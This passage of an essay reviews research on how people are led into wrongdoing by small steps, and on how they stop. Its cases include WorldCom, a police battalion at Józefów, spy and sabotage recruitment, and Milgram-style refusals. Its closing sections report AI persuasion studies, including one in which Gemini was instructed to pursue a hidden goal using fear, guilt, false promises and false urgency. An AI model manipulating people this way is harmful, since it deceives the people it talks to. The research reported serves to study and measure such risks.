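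Socialisation worked differently from what the model suggests. The manager who entered the $771 million in April 2001 had no concerns about it, because she often made entries of between $500 million and $1 billion without detailed support. Such entries were normal in her office, so nobody had to teach her that fraud was acceptable, and she had no reason to see this one as a step towards it.

The model's central claim, that people come to take corruption for granted, fits WorldCom least well. In the equipment and capital-spending departments, people became more troubled as the entries continued. They worried privately in the second quarter of 2001, and by the fourth some were refusing to take part. In the spring of 2002, Yates emailed Myers, "Where do I sign my confession?" Repetition made lying easier for participants who overstated pennies in a jar, but many of the people who handled WorldCom's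 entries grew less willing even as the entries became routine.

### A massacre without small steps

Some people take part in terrible acts with almost no lead-up. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning reconstructs the first massacre by Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of just under 500 men, most of them middle-aged and from Hamburg. Early on 13 July 1942, outside the Polish village of Józefów, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to round up the Jewish inhabitants, separate the men who could work, and shoot everyone else, including the children. He then said any of the older men who didn't feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did. By nightfall the others had killed around 1,500 people.

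About a dozen of the nearly 500 men, between 2% and 3%, dropped out before the shooting began. More dropped out once it had begun, by asking for other duties or slipping away. Browning estimates that between 10% and 20% of those assigned to the firing squads avoided shooting, so at least 80% kept shooting.

Trapp did almost the opposite of what a recruiter would do. He described the worst of the task at the start and told the men how to get out of it. If people would commit atrocities only after a series of smaller wrongs, most of the battalion should have stepped forward to be excused. Most didn't, so Józefów shows that gradual escalation isn't necessary. It may still have an effect, because nobody knows how many more men would have stepped out in a unit with a different history.

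Browning attributes much of the men's participation to conformity. They had only moments to decide, in front of the whole battalion, and a man who stepped out was leaving his comrades to do the killing without him. The difficulty of refusing in public also mattered in Milgram's experiments, although those participants faced a single stranger in a laboratory coat. At Józefów, refusing was hard even before any of the men had done anything he might need to justify.

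The first massacre shook the battalion's policemen. At the next one, their superiors had auxiliaries from the occupied Soviet territories do most of the shooting. Many of the policemen later killed with much less distress. Small steps may therefore have mattered more in keeping the battalion killing than in getting it to start.

The psychologist Ervin Staub would look for the earlier steps in German society. In *The Roots of Evil* (1989) he describes a "continuum of destruction", in which harming a group changes both those who inflict the harm and those who watch, making worse harm possible. Before the massacres, the Nazi state had organised boycotts of Jewish shops, taken away Jews' citizenship and begun to deport them. Most men in the battalion were adults by 1933 and had lived through these measures. Some had also taken part directly by guarding deportation trains.

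Staub's account makes it less surprising that so few men stepped out, but it is hard to test because there was no comparable battalion of Germans who had not lived through the 1930s in Germany. Daniel Goldhagen argued in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that the men killed because they shared a murderous hatred of Jews that was widespread in Germany long before the Nazis. If he is right, Trapp was asking people who were already willing. Staub and Goldhagen disagree about when that willingness developed, and the men's behaviour on one morning is not enough evidence to decide between them.

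Staub's steps also differ from gradual entrapment because most of the policemen had only watched, or benefited, as others acted, whereas the clerk is led from one of their own acts to the next. Watching can change people, but if it counts as a step, almost any life can be described as a gradual progression towards whatever the person did last.

### What intelligence officers say about small favours

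Sullivan seems to have improvised, but intelligence officers recruit people for a living and have written about how to do it. In a 2013 article in *Studies in Intelligence*, a CIA journal, Randy Burkett discusses MICE, the traditional list of reasons why people agree to spy: money, ideology, compromise (someone has a hold over them) and ego. He proposes adding a framework from the work of Robert Cialdini, whose zoo-trip experiment showed that refusing a large request can make people more likely to agree to a smaller one. The framework's six principles are reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof.

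Reciprocation and commitment matter most when recruiters lead people in by small steps. Someone who has accepted a gift tends to feel that they owe something, and someone who has done one favour may feel inconsistent if they refuse a similar one. An intelligence officer might ask an official in a trade ministry to explain a published budget over lunch, then ask for the ministry's internal telephone list, and later for a draft policy. Handing over the list matters more than what it contains, because the official has now broken a rule for a foreigner. This gives the officer leverage as well as a friendship, and the officer may never need to mention that leverage.

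This doctrine is weaker evidence than it looks, because its account of commitment comes from the same research as the petition and road-sign experiments and so doesn't confirm them independently. Officers also spend a long time looking for suitable people, such as those with debts or a grievance, before asking for anything. A recruit who then accepts every step may have been willing at the outset.

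### Paid tasks over messaging apps

Since 2022, handlers working for Russia and Iran have recruited many people through messaging apps, often without meeting them. The handlers have little chance to build a friendship with these recruits, so they rely on paying them for tasks.

Israeli police and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, have described several such cases. In July 2024 they announced the arrest of a 21-year-old man from Beit Shemesh. Someone using a woman's name had contacted him on Telegram and offered him cryptocurrency for tasks such as putting up posters, hiding money at set places, and leaving threatening packages at people's doors. The authorities said he was willing to do a number of these tasks but refused when the contact asked him to kill someone.

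In October 2024 the same authorities announced the arrest of another man, a 30-year-old from Ramat Gan, and his partner. They said he began with tasks such as spraying graffiti and went on to set cars on fire, and was paid about $5,000 in all. He then agreed to murder an Israeli and started looking for weapons. He had received similar kinds of request to the man in the previous case but went further, which suggests that what each man was willing to do beforehand mattered at least as much as the order of the tasks.

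In a third Israeli case, also announced in October 2024, the authorities arrested seven people from the Haifa area and accused them of carrying out about 600 tasks for Iran over two years. Much of the work was photographing military bases, and the group allegedly received hundreds of thousands of dollars. Payments that large would explain why they did the work, with little need for a psychological explanation.

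Russian handlers have used both gradual and abrupt methods in Europe. In December 2023 a court in Lublin, Poland, convicted 14 members of a network that handlers had recruited over Telegram. The group's early tasks included putting up propaganda posters, but it later installed cameras along railway lines that carried aid to Ukraine and was preparing to derail a train. In Lithuania, by contrast, prosecutors said that a Ukrainian teenager who set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024 had been promised €10,000 and a used BMW. Such a large offer for a single arson is closer to ordinary hiring than to entrapment.

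The British case of Dylan Earl is a clear example of selection, because he seems not to have needed smaller tasks, such as posters and graffiti, to lead him up to arson. Earl was in contact over Telegram with an account linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. He organised an arson attack in March 2024 on an east London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine, recruiting others to set the fire, and discussed further attacks and a kidnapping with his contact. Police recovered the messages, which became central to the prosecution, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

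Even where the tasks did grow, selection could produce the same progression from graffiti to murder, as it could with the manager's 100 clerks. Arrests don't settle the question, because they provide very little information about people who put up one poster, took the money and stopped replying.

As in Zuckerman's telephone experiment, the payments count against self-perception as an explanation, because someone paid to spray-paint a wall needn't conclude that they support Iran or Russia. But payment gives the recruit a reason to come back, and prompt payment for a harmless task gives them some reason to believe promises of larger sums.

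Past acts probably trap recruits faster in these cases than they trapped the accountants at WorldCom. A recruit who sends a photograph to prove that a job is done has also given the handler evidence of a crime. In wartime Israel, even putting up a poster for an Iranian contact can lead to a serious charge, so a recruit who realises after two tasks who is paying them may be afraid to go to the police. Sullivan would have been exposed along with the accountants, but a handler is usually abroad and can report or abandon a recruit at almost no personal risk.

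## What makes people stop

Vinson, Normand and Yates stopped falsifying WorldCom's accounts after Normand worked out how many more false entries they would have to make that year. Until then, nobody had set them a limit, given the decision to someone new or made them justify how they were making it. Researchers have tested all three remedies, but mostly on people who were losing a company's money rather than cheating anyone.

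### Limits, newcomers and accountability

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six ways of getting people to put less into a losing investment, which Pala, Vriens and Vennix summarise in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*. People invested less if they had set minimum results below which they would change policy, if the experimenters made failure less threatening, or if the experimenters told them that others would judge how they made the decision. Writing out the pros and cons of every option didn't help, and telling people that others would judge the results of their first investment tended to make them invest more.

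That last result, about accountability, makes sense but may not be reliable. A manager whom the board judges by results can only hope that more money will rescue a failing product, while one judged by method can close it and still look competent. But other researchers later followed the original materials as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They also found none when they used more people and stronger instructions. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* argues that judging people's methods helps by making them look for information more evenly, which takes time. A short laboratory session may not allow enough time, but a real deadline, such as the end of a financial quarter, may not either.

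Limits seem to work better when someone else sets them. In 1997 Boulding and others tested five procedures on managers deciding whether to drop a failing new product. A stopping rule set by someone else made managers less likely to persist, but one they set themselves did little, contrary to what Simonson and Staw had found. Better information didn't help much either, because managers read it as more favourable than it was. These results count against Quinn's advice that Alice choose her own setting on the dial and keep to it. They also fit what happened at WorldCom, where the group that applied the rule on how long to keep reserves could also change it, and twice relaxed it under pressure.

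Boulding and others also found that having a different person make the later decision helped. Outside the laboratory, Dunegan found conditional support for this in a working organisation, and Staw, Barsade and Koput reported in 1997 that banks were more likely to acknowledge bad loans after a change of top managers. But the newcomer must have no attachment to the project. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that people who had not made the first choice but happened to favour it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. FORRT's record for Staw's experiment lists mixed results for a 2022 test by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt of changing who is responsible.

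Pala and colleagues tested a gentler kind of help. Students played a director of a supermarket chain who had backed a discount strategy, and they invested an average of about €760,000 in it out of a possible €1 million. After learning that the strategy was doing badly, students who received no help invested an average of €624,000 more. Those who received a list of factors that the company should monitor invested €489,000, and those who received a diagram of how such factors affect one another invested €433,000. The diagram reduced investment by about half a standard deviation compared with no help. However, the overall difference between the three groups just missed statistical significance, and the diagram was not reliably better than the list. Even students without help invested less than they had the first time, so the bad news had some effect by itself.

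In a project description published by the DFG, Germany's main research funder, Stefan Schulz-Hardt warns that measures like these may also lead people to abandon projects that would have recovered. That is a serious loss for a company developing a product, but nobody loses much if a clerk stops falsifying accounts too early. A firm can therefore set far stricter limits on unsupported ledger entries than on research budgets.

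### Reassurance can help or backfire

If people escalate to protect their opinion of themselves, reassuring them should make it easier to stop. Sivanathan, Molden and colleagues tested this in *The promise and peril of self-affirmation in de-escalation of commitment* (2008), using Staw's case about the two product lines. They had 38 students rank six kinds of value, such as religious and aesthetic ones. The students then chose a product line, read that it had failed, and filled in a questionnaire about either their most important value or their least important one. Those who reflected on their most important value gave the failing line $8.6 million of the next $20 million, while the others gave it $12.6 million, a large difference of 0.94 standard deviations. Another 18 students, who ranked no values and had inherited the failed choice, gave $10.2 million.

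An earlier experiment with 80 students had a similar result but is weaker evidence. After filling in a self-esteem questionnaire, students with high self-esteem gave the failing line $9.3 million, and those with low self-esteem gave it $11.5 million. Researchers can't assign self-esteem at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Praise strengthened people's commitment to a failing choice when it concerned the ability that had just failed. Sivanathan and colleagues had another 84 students play a bank manager who hired a currency trader, and the trader then did badly for five simulated years. The researchers told some students they had scored in the top 10% of their university for creativity, and told others the same about decision-making. They then measured how much time, support and promotion the students would give the trader. Compared with no praise, praise for creativity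 lowered this commitment by 0.56 standard deviations, while praise for decision-making raised it by 0.65.

Sivanathan and colleagues think that praise for decision-making reminded students of the standard they had failed to meet. But they didn't measure how threatened anyone felt, and students in a pilot test had rated creativity nearly as relevant to the task as decision-making (5.5 against 6.3). A simpler explanation is that the praise, presented as a test result showing a talent for "sound and profitable" decisions, gave students a reason to think that the hire was sensible and the trader unlucky.

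A colleague who wants the clerk to stop would do better to say "you've been a good friend to me" than "you're an excellent bookkeeper". A manager who wants the clerk to carry on could use the second remark. Reminding the clerk of their own goodness might also make wrongdoing feel more permissible, although the evidence for that kind of moral licensing is thin. These students were all deciding what to do about a bad investment, and a questionnaire about aesthetics may not be enough to stop a clerk who has cheated a bank.

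### Refusing in company

In 16 variations of Milgram's experiment in which the experimenter ordered shocks to a protesting learner, 60% of the 540 participants disobeyed at some point, according to Miller's *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*.

In one of the most effective variations, Milgram had the participant share the teacher's work with two actors posing as participants. One actor refused to go on at 150 volts, and the other a little later. Most participants then refused as well. Meeus and Raaijmakers, two Dutch psychologists, ordered people to make upsetting remarks to a job applicant during a test, and found that defiant peers reduced obedience there too.

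Burger's 2009 replication also included a defiant actor, but it made little difference. With the actor, 19 of 30 people (63%) were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 28 of 40 (70%) without. With groups this small, the actor could have reduced obedience by as much as 29 percentage points or raised it by 16, so the result doesn't rule out a useful effect. Still, it suggests that one person's refusal has less influence than Milgram's variation might lead people to expect.

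Burger used one actor instead of Milgram's two, made the refusal less dramatic, and had the actor quit before the participant had given any shocks. He expected the early refusal to make disobedience easier, but Miller suggests that participants may not yet have felt enough conflict to be looking for a way out. By 150 volts, Milgram's participants had pressed a third of the switches and heard the learner demand to leave, so many already wanted to stop and only needed to see that they could. Burger's participants may also have thought that an actor who quit so early was just squeamish.

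The number of actors probably matters too. A participant might put one refusal down to that person's temperament, but a second suggests that the task is the problem. After both of Milgram's actors had left, the participant also had to do their work, which made it harder to feel like a minor contributor. Burger changed all three features at once, so we can't tell from his experiment which of them made the difference. Miller doubts that anyone can usefully compare the two experiments.

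An authority can also stop the harm. When Milgram's experimenter told participants to stop, they did. In another variation, two experimenters gave opposite orders, and nobody continued to 450 volts. Refusing one authority takes less courage when it means obeying another. For the clerk, the other authority might be an auditor with as much standing in the firm as the manager.

If timing matters as much as Miller suggests, an ally should speak up when the clerk is already uneasy. A colleague who refuses to backdate a form in April may only look fussy, but could make a big difference in June by saying "I'm not changing that figure, and I don't think you should either". At WorldCom, Schneeman and DiCicco worked in other parts of the company, and when they refused to make the entries, head office made them itself. Vinson and Normand had each other, and both were ready to resign in October 2000,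 but that was not enough against a finance chief who could talk to them together.

### Turning the victim into someone familiar

Grzyb and Dolinski tried 15 variations. The most effective one persuaded teachers that the learner shared their opinions, and about half then refused. Grzyb told Sankowska-Nazarewicz that the persuasion took only two minutes. The teacher and the learner each marked their agreement with eight statements on subjects such as abortion and the death penalty. The experimenter checked the answers and remarked that a match of 98.4% was extremely rare. The experimenter told a second group that they disagreed with the learner to the same extent, and told a third group nothing about the answers.

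In most of the team's experiments, about nine in ten people pressed every button, so a refusal rate of one half is a big change. But it comes from a single variation, and the sessions ended at 150 volts. A recruiter can also avoid such refusals by keeping the victim abstract. The clerk has no opinions in common with a bank, but might feel differently after having lunch with the loan officer who will lose her job over the false account.

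Before the sessions, the team measured participants' empathy, their sense of control over their lives and their belief in a culture of honour. None of these predicted who would refuse. Grzyb thinks experience matters more than personality. He says the people who left early had all had to resist someone before. One had been an activist in Poland's Solidarity movement, and another had grown up in a tough neighbourhood. His impression comes from talking to a few dozen people who had just refused, and they may have been more likely than the others to remember past defiance. If he is right, people could get better at refusing with practice, but testing that would require giving the practice to some people and not to others.

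### How a protest becomes a refusal

Milgram taped his sessions, and researchers have since used the recordings to study how people refused. Modigliani and Rochat (1995), in *The Role of Interaction Sequences and the Timing of Resistance*, found that participants who began to object early were more likely to break off. An early objection may make later refusal more likely, much as agreeing to a small request can make people more likely to agree to a larger one, since someone who has said "I don't like this" would be inconsistent to carry on willingly. But the same pattern could appear even if objecting had no effect, because the people most troubled by the shocks would tend both to object early and to refuse later.

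In *The Repertoire of Resistance* (2015), Matthew Hollander analysed 117 recordings and found six kinds of resistance. Participants fell silent, sighed or swore, laughed uneasily, spoke to the learner, raised the problem with the experimenter, or tried outright to stop. Those who obeyed to the end did most of these things too. The biggest difference was in outright attempts to stop, such as saying "I can't do this any more". Nearly everyone who eventually refused made one, compared with fewer than one in five of those who obeyed.

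At least four in five of the obedient participants never clearly tried to leave, however miserable they sounded. This figure is more informative than the one for participants who stopped, since people who stop can be expected to say so. Many of the obedient participants only hinted that they wanted to leave. A remark like "He's in pain in there" lets the experimenter decide what happens next and answer "please continue", whereas "I'm not doing any more" needs no answer. Similarly, the clerk who asks in June "are you sure about this figure?" lets the manager simply say yes.

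One clear attempt to stop was often not enough, because the experimenter argued back. *Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Gibson, 2013) shows that the experimenter went well beyond the four set replies and that some sessions turned into long debates. When he told people that they had no choice, some answered that they certainly did. In some sessions he left the room, supposedly to check with the learner, and came back and said that the learner was willing to go on. People who refused therefore had to resist new arguments as well as repeated orders. Similarly, Vinson had told Yates that she was planning to resign, but Sullivan's aircraft carrier analogy persuaded her to stay.

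### Making it cheaper to leave

A helper who has broken the law needs more than the right words, because stopping may mean prosecution. In the earlier calculation of the clerk's legal risk, the clerk faced a penalty *P* for past falsifications and an extra penalty *a* for one more, and had a chance *q* of never being caught after continuing. Suppose that the authorities now offer to impose only a fraction *L* of the penalty on someone who confesses. The clerk does better by continuing only when

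(1 − *q*) × (*P* + *a*) < *L* × *P*, or *q* > 1 − *L* × *P* / (*P* + *a*)

After ten falsifications of equal size and with no leniency, a 9% chance of escape is enough to make continuing worthwhile. If confession halves the penalty, the clerk needs a 55% chance. If confession removes the penalty entirely, continuing is never better than confessing. Leniency therefore weakens a recruiter's hold most after many steps, when that hold is strongest. But it does not affect the clerk's salary, which mattered more to Vinson than the law did.

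Competition authorities have offered leniency to firms that confess to being in a cartel, a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. The U.S. Department of Justice has had a leniency policy since 1978, but firms rarely used it until 1993, when the department made full immunity automatic for the first firm to confess before an investigation began. According to department officials, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

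Leniency for firms that confess can produce more confessions without reducing the number of cartels. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, the economist Nathan Miller (2009) therefore looked for signs of both better detection and fewer new cartels in two decades of American cases. Better detection should make the number of discovered cartels jump at first. If fewer firms then form cartels, the number should later fall below its old level. Miller found both changes. The fall could also mean that cartels got better at hiding, and some firms confess only after their cartel has broken up. Still, this evidence is better than the evidence for most of the other measures.

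Laboratory evidence is more mixed. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Bigoni and colleagues had people play firms that could agree on prices. Leniency discouraged them from forming cartels but made the surviving cartels more stable, apparently because members feared what the others would do to anyone who broke the agreement. Prices fell to the competitive level only when the experimenters paid people for reporting their cartels.

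Motta and Polo pointed out in 2003 that leniency can also encourage firms to join a cartel, because it lowers the penalty they expect. Offering it only to the first firm to confess limits this problem. Suppose that five firms each face a penalty of 10 and are equally likely to confess first. A firm deciding whether to join can expect an average penalty of 8 if a confession exposes the cartel, so leniency makes joining only a little less risky. A member that confesses today, before the others, is certain to avoid a penalty of 10 that it might otherwise face. The American policy also excluded firms that had coerced others or clearly led the cartel, so that nobody could recruit partners and then profit by turning them in.

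This protection weakens as the group gets smaller. With only a clerk and a manager, each has an even chance of being the first to confess, which halves the expected penalty for joining. Someone acting alone could plan on confessing and face no penalty. A general amnesty, which forgives everyone who comes forward by a set date, has the same weakness if people expect another one later. A recruiter might even reassure people that they can always come clean.

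Legal leniency also doesn't protect people from their employers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that 82% of employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Financial rewards may help to offset this risk. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in American health care, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Industries also differ in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

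A firm could also let people confess while the wrongdoing is still small. An auditor might ask each clerk in private whether any figures need correcting, and promise to forgive small amounts. The past wrongs can soon outweigh the next one, so the auditor would have to ask very early, perhaps straight after the altered figure in June. Forgiving only small amounts also answers the objection about entry, because nobody could plan a fraud on the bank that relied on being forgiven.

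### Tested and untested measures

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Two peers who refuse partway through | experiments; one early refuser had no clear effect |
| Telling people that the victim shares their views | one experimental variation |
| A stopping rule set by someone else | experiments on investment |
| A different person making the next decision | mostly favourable, unless the newcomer likes the project |
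| Reassurance about an unrelated quality | small experiments on investment |
| Judging the method, not the result | one favourable experiment and two failures to repeat it |
| Leniency for the first to confess | experiments and American cartel cases |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | a laboratory experiment and a comparison of industries |
| A visible way out, such as Grzyb's red button | plausibility |
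| Practice in refusing | plausibility |
| An early, private chance to confess | plausibility |

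## How people respond when a machine makes the requests

Many of Milgram's participants seem to have kept giving shocks because they dreaded telling the experimenter to his face that he was wrong. Few people worry about seeming rude to a machine, so if that dread was the main reason for obedience, people should refuse a machine more readily than a human experimenter. But they may also assume that a machine is competent and has no motives of its own, which would make its requests harder to question.

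### A robot gives the orders

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Dolinski (2023) had a humanoid robot give the orders in a shortened version of Milgram's procedure that ends at the tenth button, or 150 volts. Twenty people took orders from the robot and 20 from a professor. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 people in each group (90%) pressed all ten buttons. The two who disobeyed the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who disobeyed the robot both stopped at the eighth.

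Although the percentages matched, each group had only 20 people, so the true rate of obedience to the robot could be about 21 percentage points lower or higher than the rate for the professor. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if about half of people or fewer would obey a robot. Still, most people will probably follow a robot this far, because 18 out of 20 did, which would be surprising if the true rate were much below 70%.

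The robot also had a university's backing. It followed the researchers' script, and participants presumably knew that someone had set up the session. Some may have been obeying the researchers and treating the robot as a messenger. A chatbot that contacted the clerk unexpectedly would have no such backing.

Konrad Maj, who supervised the experiment, told Science in Poland that people are willing to go on hurting someone even when the robot "escalates demands". That is true, but it doesn't show the escalation made any difference. Nobody seems to have repeated Dolinski and Grzyb's one-shock test with a robot.

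Other evidence suggests that people trust robots more than they should. In research on evacuating a burning building, most people followed a robot's directions into a dark room with no visible exit. But people trying to escape a fire have a good reason to take advice, unlike people giving electric shocks.

### Dull tasks and embarrassing ones

Several experiments have kept Milgram's verbal prods but replaced the shocks with harmless work. In 2013, Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba had people change the extensions of computer files from "jpg" to "png" in batches of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and finally 5,000. Participants didn't know in advance how many batches there were. Their supervisor was either a person or a small humanoid robot. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, gave people the same kind of work under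 a larger robot, which prodded them when they paused for more than ten seconds.

Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?*, had either a character on a screen or a person on a video call give participants up to 18 increasingly embarrassing instructions. These included galloping like a horse and putting a condom on a banana.

| Task | Obeyed the machine | Obeyed the human |
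|---|---|---|
| Renaming files, 2013 | 46% | 86% |
| Renaming files, 2025 | 63% | 75% |
| Eighteen embarrassing tasks | about 45% | about 45% |
| Shocks up to 150 volts | 90% | 90% |

It isn't clear how meaningful the 2025 difference is. Obedience to the robot is "notably lower" in the paper's abstract, but Maj calls it "slightly lower" in an account from SWPS University. An experiment needs about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point gap, and laboratory studies of obedience rarely have that many.

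People also worked more slowly for the robot. They averaged 82 seconds per file and finished 224 files, compared with 23 seconds and 355 files under a human. Taking three and a half times as long over each file should reduce the number finished in the same time by about 72%, but the robot's group finished only 37% fewer. A few people who had almost stopped working may have raised the average time. If so, they were resisting without having to refuse, as some of Milgram's participants did when their orders came by telephone. A robot may also be easier to deceive than a supervisor who can see that someone is bored.

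Robots also did worse than humans in experiments by Haring and colleagues, in which a human or robot coach encouraged people to keep searching blurry radar images for targets when they wanted to stop. Civilians continued for an average of 21.5 minutes with a human coach and less than ten with a robot. Robots seem to lose authority during long, dull work, but the shock experiment showed no sign of this. Its ten shocks may have ended before the robot's novelty wore off, or its 40 participants may have been too few to reveal the effect.

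The Manitoba files are a good example of a series of requests whose full extent isn't clear at the start. The six batches total 6,660 files, and someone who heard that number beforehand might well have left. But the study had no comparison group that was asked to take on all the files at once, so it didn't test this.

### Requests without a body

Most AI systems that could ask people for favours have no body, which probably gives them less authority. Dolinski and Grzyb found that people obeyed a human experimenter more often when he sat in the same room. In 2011 Bainbridge and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow an odd instruction, such as to throw a book in the bin, from a robot that was physically present than from one on video. Written requests may have even less authority, since people in a quiz experiment by Schreuter changed their answers to suit a virtual assistant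 more often if it had a human voice than if it wrote to them.

The evidence is mixed, since Schneeberger's on-screen character did as well as a person on a video call. In a later version of the Manitoba experiment, half the participants obeyed a machine that looked like a computer server, 46% obeyed a humanoid robot, and 38% obeyed a disc-shaped one. These differences are too small to rank the machines, but they don't suggest that a human shape is essential.

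A machine may not need much authority to persuade people. Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had a robot try to change people's answers in tests of attention and memory. It was more persuasive when it behaved as a peer than when it controlled their rewards and penalties. If this holds more widely, a machine would get more help from the clerk by acting as an obliging colleague than as a second manager. A colleague can also ask for small favours more naturally.

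### Small requests first

A chatbot can use the foot-in-the-door technique for ordinary favours. In 2021 Martin Adam, Michael Wessel and Alexander Benlian reported an online experiment in which users were more likely to grant a customer-service chatbot's request for feedback if it had asked for something smaller first. Giving feedback is about as harmless as answering questions about soap, so the result extends the earlier research to a new kind of requester but not to wrongdoing.

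A machine may sometimes be able to get a large favour just by asking, in which case it gains little from making a small request first. In one experiment, a robot made an extreme request and then a modest one, as Cialdini had done with the counselling and the zoo trip. Surprisingly many people accepted the extreme request, and fewer than in Cialdini's experiment agreed to the modest one. Perhaps people found it amusing to say yes to a robot, or didn't expect to have to follow through.

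Aroyo, Kyohei and colleagues (2018), in *Will People Morally Crack Under the Authority of a Famous Wicked Robot?*, tested something closer to a harmful project. A robot built as a lifelike copy of the Japanese professor Hiroshi Ishiguro made 14 requests, each meant to be morally harder to accept than the last. When someone refused, it repeated the request more insistently. People complied even with requests they considered immoral, though again nobody heard the hardest request first.

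No published experiment seems to have tested whether people are more likely to harm someone when a chatbot or robot leads them to it by small steps than when it asks outright. The robot studies escalated towards apparent harm but had no comparison group, and the chatbot study, which had one, involved no harm.

### A ladder of promises

The largest test of a staged technique used by chatbots is *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). Several AI models talked to people in Britain about real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, 9,950 people had either a neutral conversation or one in which the model used one of eight persuasive strategies.

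One of these strategies, "commitment escalation", draws on Freedman and Fraser's work. The model led people through increasingly specific statements, from values they held to what they intended to do and then to an explicit pledge. The signing rate was 20.6 percentage points higher after this conversation than after a neutral one.

The 20.6-point increase from small steps was close to the average for all eight strategies, which raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points, with an average of 19.7. With about 1,000 people per strategy, chance could easily produce a gap of three or four points between any two of them. The least effective strategy was to give people facts about the issue, and the most effective was to let the model combine all the techniques freely. Most of the increase from small steps probably came from having a persuasive conversation of any kind, and the steps themselves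 may have added little or nothing.

The steps in the petition experiment involved only words. Nobody signed a milder petition or gave a few pence first, so people had no completed act from which to draw conclusions about themselves. The same chatbot also took them through the whole sequence within a few minutes, an approach that backfired when Chartrand and colleagues tried it with a human requester. The petition experiment showed no sign of such a backlash, perhaps because agreeing that child poverty is bad doesn't feel like doing anybody a favour.

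The chatbots increased signing mainly among people who already supported the petition. Getting sympathisers to do something they had not got round to is very different from leading people into something they would have refused. A recruiter for a harmful cause could still use this effect, because a short conversation may be enough to get someone who half believes in the cause to act on it for the first time.

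Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between a conversation's effect on people's opinions of a petition and its effect on whether they signed it. In their first experiment, the correlation across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation was 0.05. Similarly, Betty Vinson made WorldCom's entries without ever coming to think they were good accounting. Most research on AI persuasion has measured opinions, so it may be a poor guide to whether an AI system could get people to take part in something.

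### Raising money

In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere compared an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, with 18 professional canvassers (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. They and the model held text conversations with participants, who then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The 2,888 participants included a control group who had chatted about something neutral.

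People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more. The model persuaded somewhat more people to donate, and its donors gave larger amounts. The donations were real, but giving away 21 pence of an unexpected bonus risks very little.

Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a human or a machine, so the experiment shows how well a model can make requests but is weaker evidence of how people respond when they know a machine is making them. A chatbot that disclosed it was a machine might be less effective.

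The experiment did not vary the order or size of the requests. Each conversation led to the same single decision about the bonus, and the model had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. Afterwards, participants rated the model 12.6 points higher than the canvassers, on a 100-point scale, for building up commitment in stages. They also rated it higher on the other six techniques in the questionnaire, so their ratings may reflect how it felt to be convinced rather than a technique the model had discovered for itself.

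About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and the same choice. The earlier conversations, whether with the model or with canvassers, had no detectable effect on what people gave. If donating makes people see themselves as donors, as self-perception implies, those who had talked to the model might have been expected to give more the second time. This is a weak test, because the first gift was at most a pound and the gap was long. Still, a recruiter who wanted to build on one conversation would probably have to return well before four months had passed. The study did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect, which matters a good deal for any slow sequence of requests. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing this.

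### Telling a model to manipulate

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the company's Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to oppose the policy. In another it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. A third group read one-sided information on cards instead.

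In the policy studies, people who had talked to the model were more likely than the card readers to agree to sign a petition, but not significantly more likely to give up part of their bonus for a related cause. In the investment studies, those who had talked to the model were more willing to stake bonus money on their chosen funds, but no more willing to consult a financial adviser. The health conversations had no significant effect on either action measured.

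Telling the model to manipulate people made no significant difference to any of these actions, although it did increase some changes of belief. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it had been told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had been given only the goal. Signatures did not detectably increase with the added manipulation.

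The eight tactics the researchers counted did not include staged requests. The policy studies had something like a sequence, because participants who agreed to sign the petition could then write a statement of support, and there was also the decision about the bonus. But the researchers used these steps to measure willingness to act, and they measured it the same way for the card readers. None of the nine studies compared a large request made at once with the same request made after smaller ones. Helen King of Google DeepMind also cautions, in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026), that behaviour in a controlled laboratory setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

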